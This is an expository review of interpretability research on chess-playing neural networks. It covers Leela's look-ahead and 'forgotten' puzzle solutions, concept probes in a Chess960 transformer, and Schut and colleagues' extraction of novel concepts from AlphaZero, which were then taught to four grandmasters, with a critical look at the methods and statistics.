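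In some puzzles, the correct move was the network's top choice at a middle layer but not at the final layer. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, using much the same filters as Jenner's group. About 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the final layer replaced the solution with a quiet move, which neither captures a piece nor gives check.

Middle layers play much worse chess than the whole network and tend to favour aggressive moves, so they might select a correct sacrifice by luck. To check this, the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

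They also tested whether the middle layers' solutions depended on looking ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the special connection in layer 12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections instead. Look-ahead therefore seems necessary for at least some of these solutions. The 29.9% is a lower bound because the information can take other routes, and it is unknown how many of the other solutions also depend on look-ahead.

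The researchers suspected that the late layers override the solution because of "safety priors", general preferences for safe play that the network learned in training. Such preferences are sensible in most games, but solving a puzzle often requires giving up a piece. To test this explanation, they calculated a direction in the activations that changes how much the network's chosen moves tend to reduce the opponent's threats, as measured by Stockfish's formula. They then shifted the activations at layer 13 along this direction to weaken this tendency.

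This intervention, known as steering, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions helped much less, so the improvement didn't come only from disturbing the network.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety can keep the network from playing a sacrifice, but weaker evidence that this preference is the main reason for the forgetting, because the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. A general push towards aggression should help with puzzles whose answers are mostly aggressive, whether or not the network had already found the answer and dropped it.

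The training objective doesn't seem to cause the forgetting. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the search would have trained the network to play the solution.

These results make it risky to explain a move as the product of a plan. A quiet move that looks like part of a deep idea may reflect a general preference for safety, and the network may find a winning sacrifice but not play it. Even finding the look-ahead mechanism isn't enough to predict the move, because other preferences can outweigh it. This applies most directly to the network playing without search. The full Leela engine solves forgotten puzzles when it has enough time to search, and AlphaZero also searches before it moves.

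### Human concepts in Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues make claims about understanding in their Chess960 study, but their evidence comes only from probes. They probed their transformer for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The probes did worse in the later layers and on Chess960's unfamiliar positions.

The fall in the later layers may be related to how soon the concepts matter in a game. In the Hex agent, patterns that would matter only later were easiest to read from the middle layers, while patterns that could win immediately were easiest to read from the last layers. The six chess concepts are mostly long-term, so if the transformer works similarly, they should become harder to read in the layers near the output.

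The Chess960 result could also have several causes. The best probe for knight outposts was right 83.6% of the time on ordinary positions and 72.4% on Chess960 positions. The network might represent outposts less well in unfamiliar positions, or along a slightly different direction from the one the probe learned. To investigate, Lomasov and colleagues also trained probes on Chess960 positions alone, but the accuracy for outposts was still only 72.5%. They had just 40 positions per concept, so these probes may have had too little data.

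Another possible cause is the design of the probes. Lomasov and colleagues recorded the activations for a position together with the move the network chose. For a concept such as advancing the kingside pawns, the move may reveal whether the concept is present. The network plays Chess960 much worse, so it may choose the typical move less often, which could make the probe less accurate even if the network represents the position equally well.

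An intervention would test more directly whether the network relies on memorised patterns. Researchers could shift the activations along the outpost direction in Chess960 positions and see whether the network becomes more likely to put a knight on an outpost. If the same shift had this effect in ordinary chess but not in Chess960, the case for memorised patterns would be much stronger.

### What an explanation can claim

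Suppose a commentator says that AlphaZero pushed its pawn to d5 because Black's king was in danger. A successful probe for king safety would show that someone can read the danger from AlphaZero's activations, but not that AlphaZero used this information to choose the move.

A behavioural test could show that AlphaZero reliably attacks exposed kings when the position requires it. That would make the explanation more plausible, but the search might find the attacks by calculation, without the network using any general concept of king safety.

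Patching could show that the pawn move depends on the activations around Black's king in this position. But patching replaces everything those activations contain, so it wouldn't show that king safety was what mattered. The commentator's explanation would be easier to defend if the altered position made the king safe and changed little else.

Steering along a king-safety direction tests the named concept more directly. If making the king appear safer in the activations stopped AlphaZero from pushing the pawn, while random changes of the same size did not, the commentator could reasonably say "because". The test would have to include the search, since changing the policy head's preference might not change the move AlphaZero plays. Even then, steering might also affect related concepts, such as the number of attacking pieces.

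McGrath's group found evidence that people can read human concepts from AlphaZero's network, but this evidence does not yet show why the network plays a particular move. Schut's group went further by amplifying their own concept vectors in AlphaZero's activations, but they first had to find vectors for ideas that nobody had written down.

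## Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero's search

A linear probe needs labelled examples to learn from, so McGrath's group could look only for concepts that a person had already turned into a formula. Schut's group took examples from AlphaZero's tree search instead, which let them look for concepts they couldn't specify in advance. When the search rates one line of play above another, the better line may involve a concept that the other lacks. If positions in the better line consistently score higher along some direction in the network's activations, that direction is a candidate for the concept.

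*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the 2025 article, gives much of the technical detail. Schut and colleagues call such an idea a dynamic concept because it shows up in a sequence of positions, whereas a static concept, like having the bishop pair, is present or absent in a single position.

### Positions where two versions disagree

Most positions in most games call for nothing unusual, so Schut and colleagues first had to choose which ones to study. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, and searched AlphaZero's games for positions where the two policy heads ranked different moves first. Their preprint reports 3,974 such positions. A 75-point lead is modest, since the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, counting a draw as half a point.

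This was meant to find ideas that the network learned late. In McGrath's plots, the network picks up material and king safety fairly early in training, so two strong versions should agree about most positions that depend only on those concepts. Where they disagree, the answer is more likely to depend on something complicated.

But two networks can also disagree when the moves are about equally good. McGrath and colleagues saw this in the Ruy Lopez, where training runs differed by chance in which of two good replies they preferred. So a disagreement is only a reason to look more closely at the position.

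### Two lines from the same search

In one position that Schut and colleagues discuss, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king on f8. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the queenside, away from the king. This is slow and gives Black time to improve its position, but the researchers say it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

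For each position, they run the search and save two rollouts from the tree. The chosen rollout follows the search's highest-rated moves to some depth $T$. The inferior rollout is another path through the same tree, with a lower estimated value or fewer visits. In the example, the chosen rollout begins with the queen move, and an inferior one might begin with the capture on h5. They then compute the network's activations for every position in both rollouts.

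Schut and colleagues consider why the search might choose one rollout over another. The chosen plan may increase something, such as the activity of White's pieces, or avoid something, such as the loss of a piece. The choice may also be arbitrary because the two rollouts are about equally good. There is nothing to learn from arbitrary choices, so the researchers ignore pairs of rollouts with similar values and visit counts.

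The two rollouts in a pair still differ in many ways. The queen move and the capture lead to positions with different pieces on different squares, and White may have a different number of pawns. The researchers therefore add inferior rollouts that follow the chosen one for at least one move before leaving it. These leave no later than five moves before the end of the chosen rollout, so that each inferior line has some length. With more comparisons, an accidental difference is less likely to appear in all of them.

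### The optimisation problem

Write $z_t^+$ for the activations at step $t$ of the chosen rollout, and $z_{t,j}^-$ for those at step $t$ of the inferior rollout that leaves it at step $j$. The group look for a vector $v$ that solves this problem:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t\le T \text{ and } j\le T-5$$

The inequalities require the chosen rollout to score at least as high as the inferior ones along $v$ at every step. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, favours vectors with few nonzero weights, as the L1 penalty did for the probes. The researchers use this sparsity to express the idea that a concept contains nothing superfluous. If a concept matters only for the player carrying out the plan, they apply the inequalities to every second position.

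The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The group solved it with cvxpy, a standard software package for such problems.

As printed, however, the problem has a useless solution, in which every weight in $v$ is zero. Both sides of every inequality are then zero, so all the inequalities hold, and no other vector has a smaller sum. Excluding the zero vector would not help, because there would then be no minimum. Halving the weights of any vector that satisfies the inequalities gives another that also satisfies them and has half the sum.

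The usual remedy is to require a score that is higher by a fixed margin, such as 1, rather than one that is at least as high. Schut and colleagues state no margin or other normalisation in their preprint, even in the appendix, and the inequalities have the same form in the 2025 article. The group must have used one or the other, because a zero vector could not have produced some of their test results.

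The missing detail matters to anyone repeating the work. Raising the margin from 1 to 2 would only double every weight, leaving the direction unchanged. But the margin can't apply at steps before two rollouts separate, because their activations are identical there, and a researcher who allowed some comparisons to fail could find a different direction. AlphaZero's code would show which method was used, but Schut and colleagues could not release it because it is proprietary.

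### A toy case with three activations

An invented layer with three activations shows what the margin and the additional comparisons do. Say the chosen rollout reaches a position with activations (3, 2, 1), while the inferior rollout reaches one with activations (2, 2, 2). Only the difference between them matters, which is (1, 0, −1). With a margin of 1, the vector must satisfy

$$v_1 - v_3 \ge 1$$

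The smallest possible sum is 1, and many vectors achieve it. Two examples are (1, 0, 0), which would mean the plan raises the first activation, and (0, 0, −1), which would mean it lowers the third. Mixtures such as (0.5, 0, −0.5) have the same sum but use more activations, so minimising the sum encourages sparse vectors without guaranteeing them.

In another comparison, the chosen rollout has activations (4, 3, 1) and the inferior one has (3, 2, 1). The difference is (1, 1, 0), so the vector must also satisfy $v_1 + v_2 \ge 1$.

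| Vector | Sum of sizes | Gain in the first comparison | Gain in the added comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, −0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only (1, 0, 0) now meets both requirements with a sum of 1. The added comparison rules out the explanation based on the third activation.

In AlphaZero, the comparisons constrain the vector much less. If a chosen rollout had 15 positions and inferior rollouts left it at ten different points, there would be at most 150 comparisons, while the vector has 16,384 weights. With so many weights, a solver can nearly always satisfy all the comparisons unless some contradict each other, as (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) would. It could probably find a vector even if a coin toss decided which rollout was labelled as chosen. Finding a vector is therefore very weak evidence of a concept, and stronger evidence has to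 come from how the vector performs on other positions.

The sign of the vector is also a convention. For a plan that avoids something, the researchers reverse the inequality, which flips the vector's sign. A plan to open the position is mathematically indistinguishable from a plan to stop it from becoming closed.

### Testing the method on familiar concepts

Before using the optimisation to find unknown concepts, the group tested it on static concepts that people had already labelled. Some concerned the pieces, and others came from Stockfish's evaluation and the Strategic Test Suite, a public collection of chess positions sorted by theme. The labels supplied the inequalities for these concepts, so the group did not need the search.

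Schut and colleagues then checked how often the inequalities held on positions they had not used to find the vectors. At layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into its heads, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the piece concepts, 92% for the strategic themes and 76% for the Stockfish concepts. If each inequality compares a position that has the concept with one that doesn't, a random vector should satisfy about half of them, so 76% is about halfway between chance and a perfect score. The lower score may not be due to the method, since McGrath's group had already found that some Stockfish terms, such as imbalance, are hard to read from AlphaZero's last layers.

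These figures are also the evidence that the vectors were not zero, because a zero vector satisfies every inequality as printed, on any position, and so would have scored 100% throughout.

The method could find a good vector from about ten examples, whereas McGrath's group generally trained each probe on 100,000 positions. Ten examples can determine 16,384 weights only if most of them are zero, so the result fits the assumption that some concepts depend on few activations. Needing so little data is also useful in practice, since a researcher looking for a new idea will have few examples of it at first.

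The group then amplified the vectors by shifting a layer's activations along them. In the toy layer, amplifying (1, 0, 0) might change the activations from (3, 2, 1) to (5, 2, 1). Amplification changed the network's play, which shows that the later layers respond to these directions.

As with any steering experiment, a change in the network's moves supports a concept only if the new moves fit the concept and random vectors of the same size have less effect. A chess player can say what the new moves should look like for a labelled theme from the test suite, but a concept that nobody has named has no such independent standard, so this test can't confirm that the vector represents what the researchers think it does.

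### One direction for a whole plan

All of this assumes that a single direction can account for a plan, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several concepts. Suppose the first activation in the toy layer measures White's space and the second measures the safety of White's king. A plan that improves both gives the difference (1, 1, 0). The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and any mixture of them, then satisfy the comparison equally well. More comparisons help only if they include cases where one improves without the other.

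Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), examines what happens to concept vectors when two features tend to appear together. She used artificial images of coloured shapes, with red and triangles appearing together more often in each successive version. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became entangled. A standard measure of a concept's influence then gave red a higher score for the class of striped triangles, although red is irrelevant to that class. Chess has many features that tend to appear together, such as open lines and attacking chances, so a vector that seems to represent one of them may partly represent the other.

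The thesis also shows that a vector can depend on location. When Schut took examples with stripes on only one side of the picture, the resulting vectors reflected that side. AlphaZero's vectors could have the same problem, because a concept vector gives a separate weight to every activation on every square. A sparse vector uses only a few activations, and so at most a few squares. If the researchers found it in a position with a strong knight on d5, it might give a score of zero to an equally strong knight on e4, even though a chess player would consider both examples of the same idea.

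Requiring the chosen rollout to score higher at every step also makes it harder to find plans that worsen a position before improving it. Suppose a measure of pressure on the black king is 1, 1 and 4 at three steps of the chosen rollout and 2, 2 and 2 in the inferior one. The plan ends with much more pressure, but the solver must reject the measure because it is lower at the first two steps. The method can find such a plan only if the network also has a direction that represents the prospect of later pressure and is already higher in the chosen rollout at the start. AlphaZero's network may well have such directions, since it learns to predict the result of the game, but a human player might find them harder to understand than the pressure itself.

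Schut's experiments used image classifiers and human-labelled concepts, so they can't show how serious these problems are in AlphaZero, but they make it risky to treat each vector as one clean idea. The group's own examples leave the same doubt. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be immediately clear what two positions for the same concept have in common.

### Prototypes and a student

A vector taken from one position may apply only to that position. To test whether it applies more widely, the researchers look for prototypes. They run the search on other positions, save a chosen and an inferior rollout for each, and keep the positions where the chosen rollout scores at least as high along the vector as the inferior one at every step. The position with the queen move to c1 is a prototype of a concept they describe roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

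Even a meaningless vector should pass this test often enough to collect some prototypes. If every step were an independent coin toss, a random vector would pass at ten steps in a row in only about one in a thousand positions. But consecutive positions share most of their pieces, so a vector that happens to favour the chosen rollout at the first step will often favour it at the rest.

The group therefore added a teachability filter, which tests whether a concept's prototypes help another player learn. The teacher is the fully trained AlphaZero network, and the student is an earlier checkpoint that can already play chess. For the student, the researchers choose the latest checkpoint whose policy head gives the highest probability to the same move as the teacher's on less than 20% of the prototypes.

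They then divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{a} \pi_t(a\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_t(a\mid x)}{\pi_s(a\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_t(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the teacher's policy head gives to move $a$ in position $x$, and $\pi_s(a\mid x)$ is the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree completely. If the teacher gives two moves probabilities of 90% and 10% and the student gives them 50% each, the position contributes about 0.37. Once the student has moved to 80% and 20%, it contributes about 0.04. The student receives only positions and move probabilities, with no vector and no explanation. Afterwards, the researchers count how often it chooses the teacher's move on the test prototypes.

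A weak player can learn something from almost any lesson by a strong one, so improvement alone would prove little. For comparison, the group trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They avoided human games because weaker play or unfamiliar positions might have put a student trained on them at a disadvantage.

The students trained on prototypes learned faster. In the examples that Schut and colleagues plot, after 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student did as well on the test prototypes as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. The student had not seen the test prototypes, so it could not have memorised their answers.

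The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did, so some of the benefit must have been general. This makes the result harder to interpret. Perhaps the prototypes were sharper positions, in which the right move matters more, and the students learned more chess from each one. A better comparison would be to train students on equally difficult positions that don't share a concept. Schut and colleagues describe a baseline in the preprint that uses random vectors, and in the later article they say that a random vector would lead to no improvement. If the positions for that baseline came from the same pool, it rules out much of this alternative explanation.

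The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The 2025 article attributes this to the rule for choosing a student, which suggests that many candidates failed before any teaching began. For some, there may have been no checkpoint that played reasonable chess but missed the teacher's moves often enough to qualify as a student. The 97.6% therefore probably overstates the share of concepts that a student tried and failed to learn.

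The plotted examples used the checkpoint from step 16,000 as the student. In the earlier study by McGrath's group, Kramnik judged that AlphaZero's understanding of material improved greatly after that point. If the two training runs were similar, the student was still learning what its pieces were worth, and an idea that was new to it may be familiar to club players. Teachability is evidence that the prototypes contain something useful, but finding out whether people already know it required a separate test.

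### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

Schut and colleagues explain that novelty is hard to judge by eye, because a new idea nearly always has some connection to an old one, such as sacrificing material or creating a long-term weakness, and has to be described in existing words. They wanted a measure that doesn't depend on a description, so they compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters.

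They first ran 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of each layer's activations, which is the number of independent directions they cover. For example, the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have a rank of 2 because the third is the sum of the other two. The researchers treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts.

| Layer | Grandmaster games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
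|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 412 more directions than the grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5%. The difference at layer 23 was smaller. The group looked for new concepts in these two layers. Layers 20 and 21, which seem from their sizes to belong to the value head, showed almost no difference.

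One objection is that AlphaZero's games may simply contain a wider variety of positions. Schut and colleagues reply that the rank of the input would then also be higher for AlphaZero, and it is slightly lower. This reply isn't conclusive, because the input's rank doesn't reflect new combinations of familiar features.

Suppose an input has two numbers, one for whether White has castled and one for whether the centre is closed. One collection of games has positions with either feature but never both, so its inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A second collection also includes positions with both, (1, 1). The inputs have rank 2 in both collections. If a later layer keeps the two numbers and adds a third for "castled with a closed centre", its activations for the first collection are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have rank 2. The second collection adds (1, 1, 1), which raises the rank to 3. The second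 collection has a higher rank because it includes a combination that the first happened to lack, not because it contains anything beyond human knowledge. Some of AlphaZero's 412 extra directions could have the same origin.

Rank also doesn't measure importance, because a direction along which a few positions vary slightly counts as much as one that affects every game.

For the filter itself, the group used a novelty score, which compares how well each set of games can reconstruct a particular concept vector. They used singular value decomposition to find a list of perpendicular directions for each set, starting with the directions that account for most of the activations. Write $h_i$ for the directions from human games and $a_i$ for those from AlphaZero's. The score is

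$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i h_i\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i a_i\Big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error left after reconstructing $v$ as accurately as possible from $k$ directions from human games. The second is the error using $k$ directions from AlphaZero's games. The number of directions is the same so that AlphaZero's error isn't lower merely because its games cover more directions. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better.

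In two dimensions with $k=1$, let the concept vector be (1, 0), the main human direction (0.6, 0.8) and the main AlphaZero direction (0.8, 0.6). The closest multiple of the human direction is (0.36, 0.48), which leaves a squared error of 0.64. The closest multiple of the AlphaZero direction is (0.64, 0.48), which leaves 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so this concept would pass.

The researchers accepted a concept only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ they tried. This requirement removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the teachability filter and 17 or 18 passed both tests.

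### From a better fit to a new idea

A positive novelty score shows that a vector fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, but people may still know the concept. In the two-dimensional example, the human direction fits the concept less well but still captures part of it. The score has no threshold for how small the human contribution must be, so a concept can pass even if human games reconstruct it almost as well as AlphaZero's do.

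The filter also favored the candidates, because the researchers found them in positions from AlphaZero's games and then tested whether they fit those games better than human games. Even a vector for a familiar idea might fit the games it came from more closely, because it would reflect the openings and pawn structures that AlphaZero tends to reach. Nearly three quarters of the teachable concepts passed, but it is hard to know whether that is a lot without a baseline. Researchers could get a baseline by extracting vectors for well-known concepts from AlphaZero's games in the same way and scoring them. If most of those passed too, the filter would be measuring a difference in style.

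Grandmasters' games are also an incomplete record of what grandmasters know. Every player knows that a pawn can promote to a bishop, but this almost never happens in serious play, so a sample of games would contain few examples. Players may also understand a plan but avoid it because it is risky or takes too long to calculate at the board. Schut and colleagues suggest that people play to exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy, while AlphaZero learned to play the best move. This difference in aims could produce different positions even if both had the same knowledge.

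The filter could also make the opposite error and reject an idea that was available in many human games but that no player has ever understood. The human directions come from AlphaZero's activations on positions that people reached, and those activations reflect what the network computes, whether or not the players noticed it. A grandmaster may reach a position that calls for a regrouping of the pieces, fail to see it and play something else. The position would still contribute to the human directions.

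To relate the new concepts to ideas players already have, the researchers drew a graph linking the vectors of discovered concepts to those of human-labelled ones. One discovered concept had links to White's space and to recapturing pieces. The researchers suggest that the plan may be to gain space, and that recaptures may occur along the way. The concept could still be new, since the novelty may lie in how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas or in the positions where it applies them. But these links make novelty a matter of degree, and the score doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar idea from a familiar one in an unusual setting.

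In the abstract of the 2025 article, Schut and colleagues call what they extracted "machine-unique knowledge". They are more cautious in a summary on the website of Schut's research group at Oxford, where they write that the concepts appear to be "at the frontier of human understanding". They base this on the improvement of the four grandmasters who studied the prototypes, not on the novelty score.

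## Teaching the extracted concepts to four grandmasters

To find out whether the concepts that passed both filters were useful to people, Schut's group recruited four grandmasters, whom they thank by name in the preprint: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three had Elo ratings between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth was between 2600 and 2700. The researchers don't reveal which player got which score.

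The researchers wanted players this strong because an idea just beyond human knowledge should be easiest to grasp for someone who already has most of that knowledge. Such players can also pick up a pattern from examples, so the researchers didn't need to put the concepts into words. Kramnik, however, had already studied AlphaZero's games for McGrath's group, so he may have had less to learn.

### Three phases

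The researchers sent the players puzzles to solve at home, in their own time. Each puzzle was a prototype position, and the solution was AlphaZero's move. Each player received four puzzles per concept in each phase. Three players studied three concepts each and the other studied four. The concepts differed between players.

In Phase 1, the players spent about two hours solving the puzzles without help, or roughly ten minutes per puzzle for those who had twelve. They wrote down the move they would play, or a ranked list of candidates, along with their thoughts about the position.

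In Phase 2, the grandmasters spent an hour on the same puzzles, this time with AlphaZero's calculations. The researchers ran a search of up to 10,000 simulations for each position and cut the tree down to a readable size, keeping the most visited line plus the second and third choices near the start.

In Phase 3, the players had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw labels showing each puzzle's concept. Chess coaches also teach with themed puzzle sets, but they can tell students what the theme is.

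The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to Phase 1 and Phase 3, so the later puzzles could be easier only by chance. They had already removed positions whose solution was known from chess theory and positions where AlphaZero's evaluation was unreliable. They did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives. They explain that its value estimates were too noisy for such a requirement, which would also have left mostly puzzles about short-term tactics.

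An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments showed the reasoning was wrong. This rule guards against lucky guesses, but someone had to judge the reasoning, and the preprint doesn't mention whether that person knew which phase an answer came from.

### The scores

All four players did better in Phase 3. The preprint gives only percentages, but Schut and colleagues report the number of correct answers in the 2025 article.

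| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last player's final score as 44%, or 7 out of 16. The article changes the score to 7 out of 15 but still lists the improvement as 6 percentage points, although it should now be 9.

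Together, the four grandmasters answered 13 of 52 puzzles correctly (25%) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. If each puzzle is treated as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 4 to 40 percentage points. The improvement is therefore probably not just luck, but it could be slight or very large. This interval is too narrow if a player's answers are correlated, as answers on the same concept might be. One player also accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. For the other three, the same calculation gives an interval of −5 to 38 points, which includes no improvement.

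The article adds an analysis by concept, in which scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept (standard error 0.12), which they call statistically significant.

That standard error is too small for the results they describe. The gains must be whole numbers that add up to 11. They vary least if five concepts gained 2 puzzles, three gained 1, three gained none and two lost 1. Writing $d_i$ for the gain on each concept and $\bar{d}$ for the average, the usual formula then gives

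$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar{d})^2}{13 \times 12}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{15.7}{156}} \approx 0.32$$

Any other combination gives a larger standard error, so the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the 7 that the published figure implies. That would still pass the usual test for significance. A cruder test that ignores the size of the gains gives weaker evidence. If scores had been equally likely to rise or fall for each of the ten concepts where they changed, eight or more would have risen about 5.5% of the time.

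Schut and colleagues describe the result more cautiously in the article than in the preprint. They no longer write that the players improved "notably", and they call the study a proof of concept that needs a larger trial before anyone can draw statistical conclusions. In the article's abstract, however, they still say it shows that machine-guided teaching is possible "at the highest human level". The scores are reasonable evidence that these players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its lines. It is harder to tell whether they had learned particular concepts, though looking at the chess itself helps.

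### A bishop move that provokes a weakness

One player solved none of the four puzzles for one concept in Phase 1 but two of the four in Phase 3. The researchers describe this concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, helped by tactical threats.

In one of the Phase 1 puzzles, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square near the centre (the letter gives the column and the number gives the row). AlphaZero put the bishop on g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, which leads to the same position as moving there immediately, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

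That pawn had helped shelter Black's king. On h6 it gives White's advancing pawns a target, which can open lines towards the king. The difference matters most in a continuation where White gives up the queen for only a knight and a bishop. With Black's pawn on h6, the king is exposed and White is better, but White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the player called the bishop move "clever" and explained why the pawn was worse on h6.

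In the second Phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to advance a pawn on the kingside (the half of the board where the kings start). AlphaZero instead made a quiet queen move to d2, which kept a black knight out of e4 and protected one of White's pawns. The move also prepared the advance of the b-pawn, which stood directly in front of White's king. Players usually leave such pawns unmoved to protect the king, but here the advance sacrifices a pawn to open the position, and White's rooks then cross the board to attack Black's king. The grandmaster could see the purpose of the queen move but said that the pawn advance "is not natural".

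In Phase 3, the same player found AlphaZero's move in two new positions. In one, White moves a bishop to b3, forcing a black rook to retreat to a passive square to defend a pawn, before White starts playing on the other side of the board. In the other, Black moves a bishop to c6, which discourages White from advancing a pawn and makes the bishop and a rook more active.

These answers fit the researchers' description of the concept, but going from none to two out of four is weak evidence of learning. Someone with a 25% chance of solving each puzzle, which was the players' average in Phase 1, would solve at least two out of four about 26% of the time.

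It is also unclear what new idea the player learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already knew how to provoke pawn weaknesses. They suggest that the novelty may be the long-term queen sacrifice that the weakness allows, but a player could solve the bishop puzzle without considering that sacrifice. The two Phase 3 solutions, as the researchers explain them, involve no queen sacrifice and depend on restricting the opponent's pieces, which strong players have long known how to do.

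Other chess players have had trouble seeing what the examples have in common. In the forum discussion of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's post on Lichess, one reader could find no theme linking the first two puzzles and wondered whether something nobody can articulate is a concept at all, or just a mixture of information in AlphaZero's weights. Another participant replied that players can know a concept without being able to put it into words. This is a fair reply, since the study tests for concepts by transfer, not description. But when nobody can say what the concept is, the only evidence that a player has learned it is improvement on new puzzles, and here that improvement amounts to two answers.

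### A plan that didn't transfer

Another concept involves playing for space even when the opponent has more material. Space is roughly the territory behind a player's advanced pawns, where the pieces can move freely.

In the Phase 1 puzzle, White is a pawn behind, but Black's pieces are badly placed. AlphaZero advances a pawn to g4, close to White's own king, and slowly builds an attack instead of trying to win the pawn back. The grandmaster found the pawn move. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, they summarised the plan well, noting that White "is not in a hurry", but admitted missing a later queen move to g2.

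In Phase 3, the grandmaster faced a similar choice and decided differently. AlphaZero pushed a pawn up the left edge of the board, from a4 to a5 and a6, to weaken Black's pawns. The grandmaster considered moving the pawn to a5 but rejected it because Black could reply by moving a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero's lines allow that reply because the rook is misplaced on c5.

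Schut and colleagues conclude that the player did not learn this concept. They suggest that people and AlphaZero weigh the same considerations differently, and that players might need more examples. This seems plausible. A grandmaster knows that space can compensate for a missing pawn but must judge how much space is enough, and four positions may be too few to adjust that judgement.

The graph that links AlphaZero's concepts to human ones gives some support for this explanation, because the concept has a negative connection to king safety. In the first puzzle, White advances the pawns that protect the king, and in the second, White leaves the king in the centre instead of moving it to safety. A player who wanted to follow AlphaZero would therefore have to give less weight to both material and king safety, which players learn to care about early on.

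This example also shows a problem with the scoring. The grandmaster received credit in Phase 1 for finding the pawn move but missed an important part of the plan behind it. The same thing happened in another example, which is presented as a case of a player learning a concept about control of the centre. In Phase 3, the player correctly moved a knight to f4 but missed AlphaZero's surprising follow-up of retreating the other knight to g1. A correct first move can show that the player has the right general idea, but not how much of the plan they have understood.

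### Other explanations for the improvement

The human study had no comparison group like the one the researchers used for the machine students. All four grandmasters studied prototypes, and none studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games or solved both sets of puzzles without teaching in between.

The players could therefore have improved for a more general reason. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, they may have started looking for more complex and counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues discuss this kind of priming in the article, though not in the preprint. They argue that top players should be harder to prime than weaker players because top players already look for such moves routinely, but they concede that the size of the effect is unclear.

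Their reply is less convincing for puzzles that also depend on AlphaZero's preferences. In one position, a grandmaster chose to sacrifice a bishop for an attack, which leads to a draw, while AlphaZero made a quiet pawn move that preserved White's advantage. After seeing AlphaZero's move, the grandmaster called their own choice "too emotional". A player who learned from such examples to prefer quieter moves could score better on several concepts in Phase 3 without having learned any of them. There is also reason to expect a general benefit because training on prototypes improved the machine students' play in random positions too.

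The group could have tested for priming by including some Phase 3 puzzles on concepts the player had not studied. It could have taken these from other players' sets, since the players studied different concepts. If a player improved just as much on these, the improvement would have to be general. This would have taken more of the grandmasters' time, which was already the main limit on the study's size, but even four such puzzles per player would have made the result easier to interpret.

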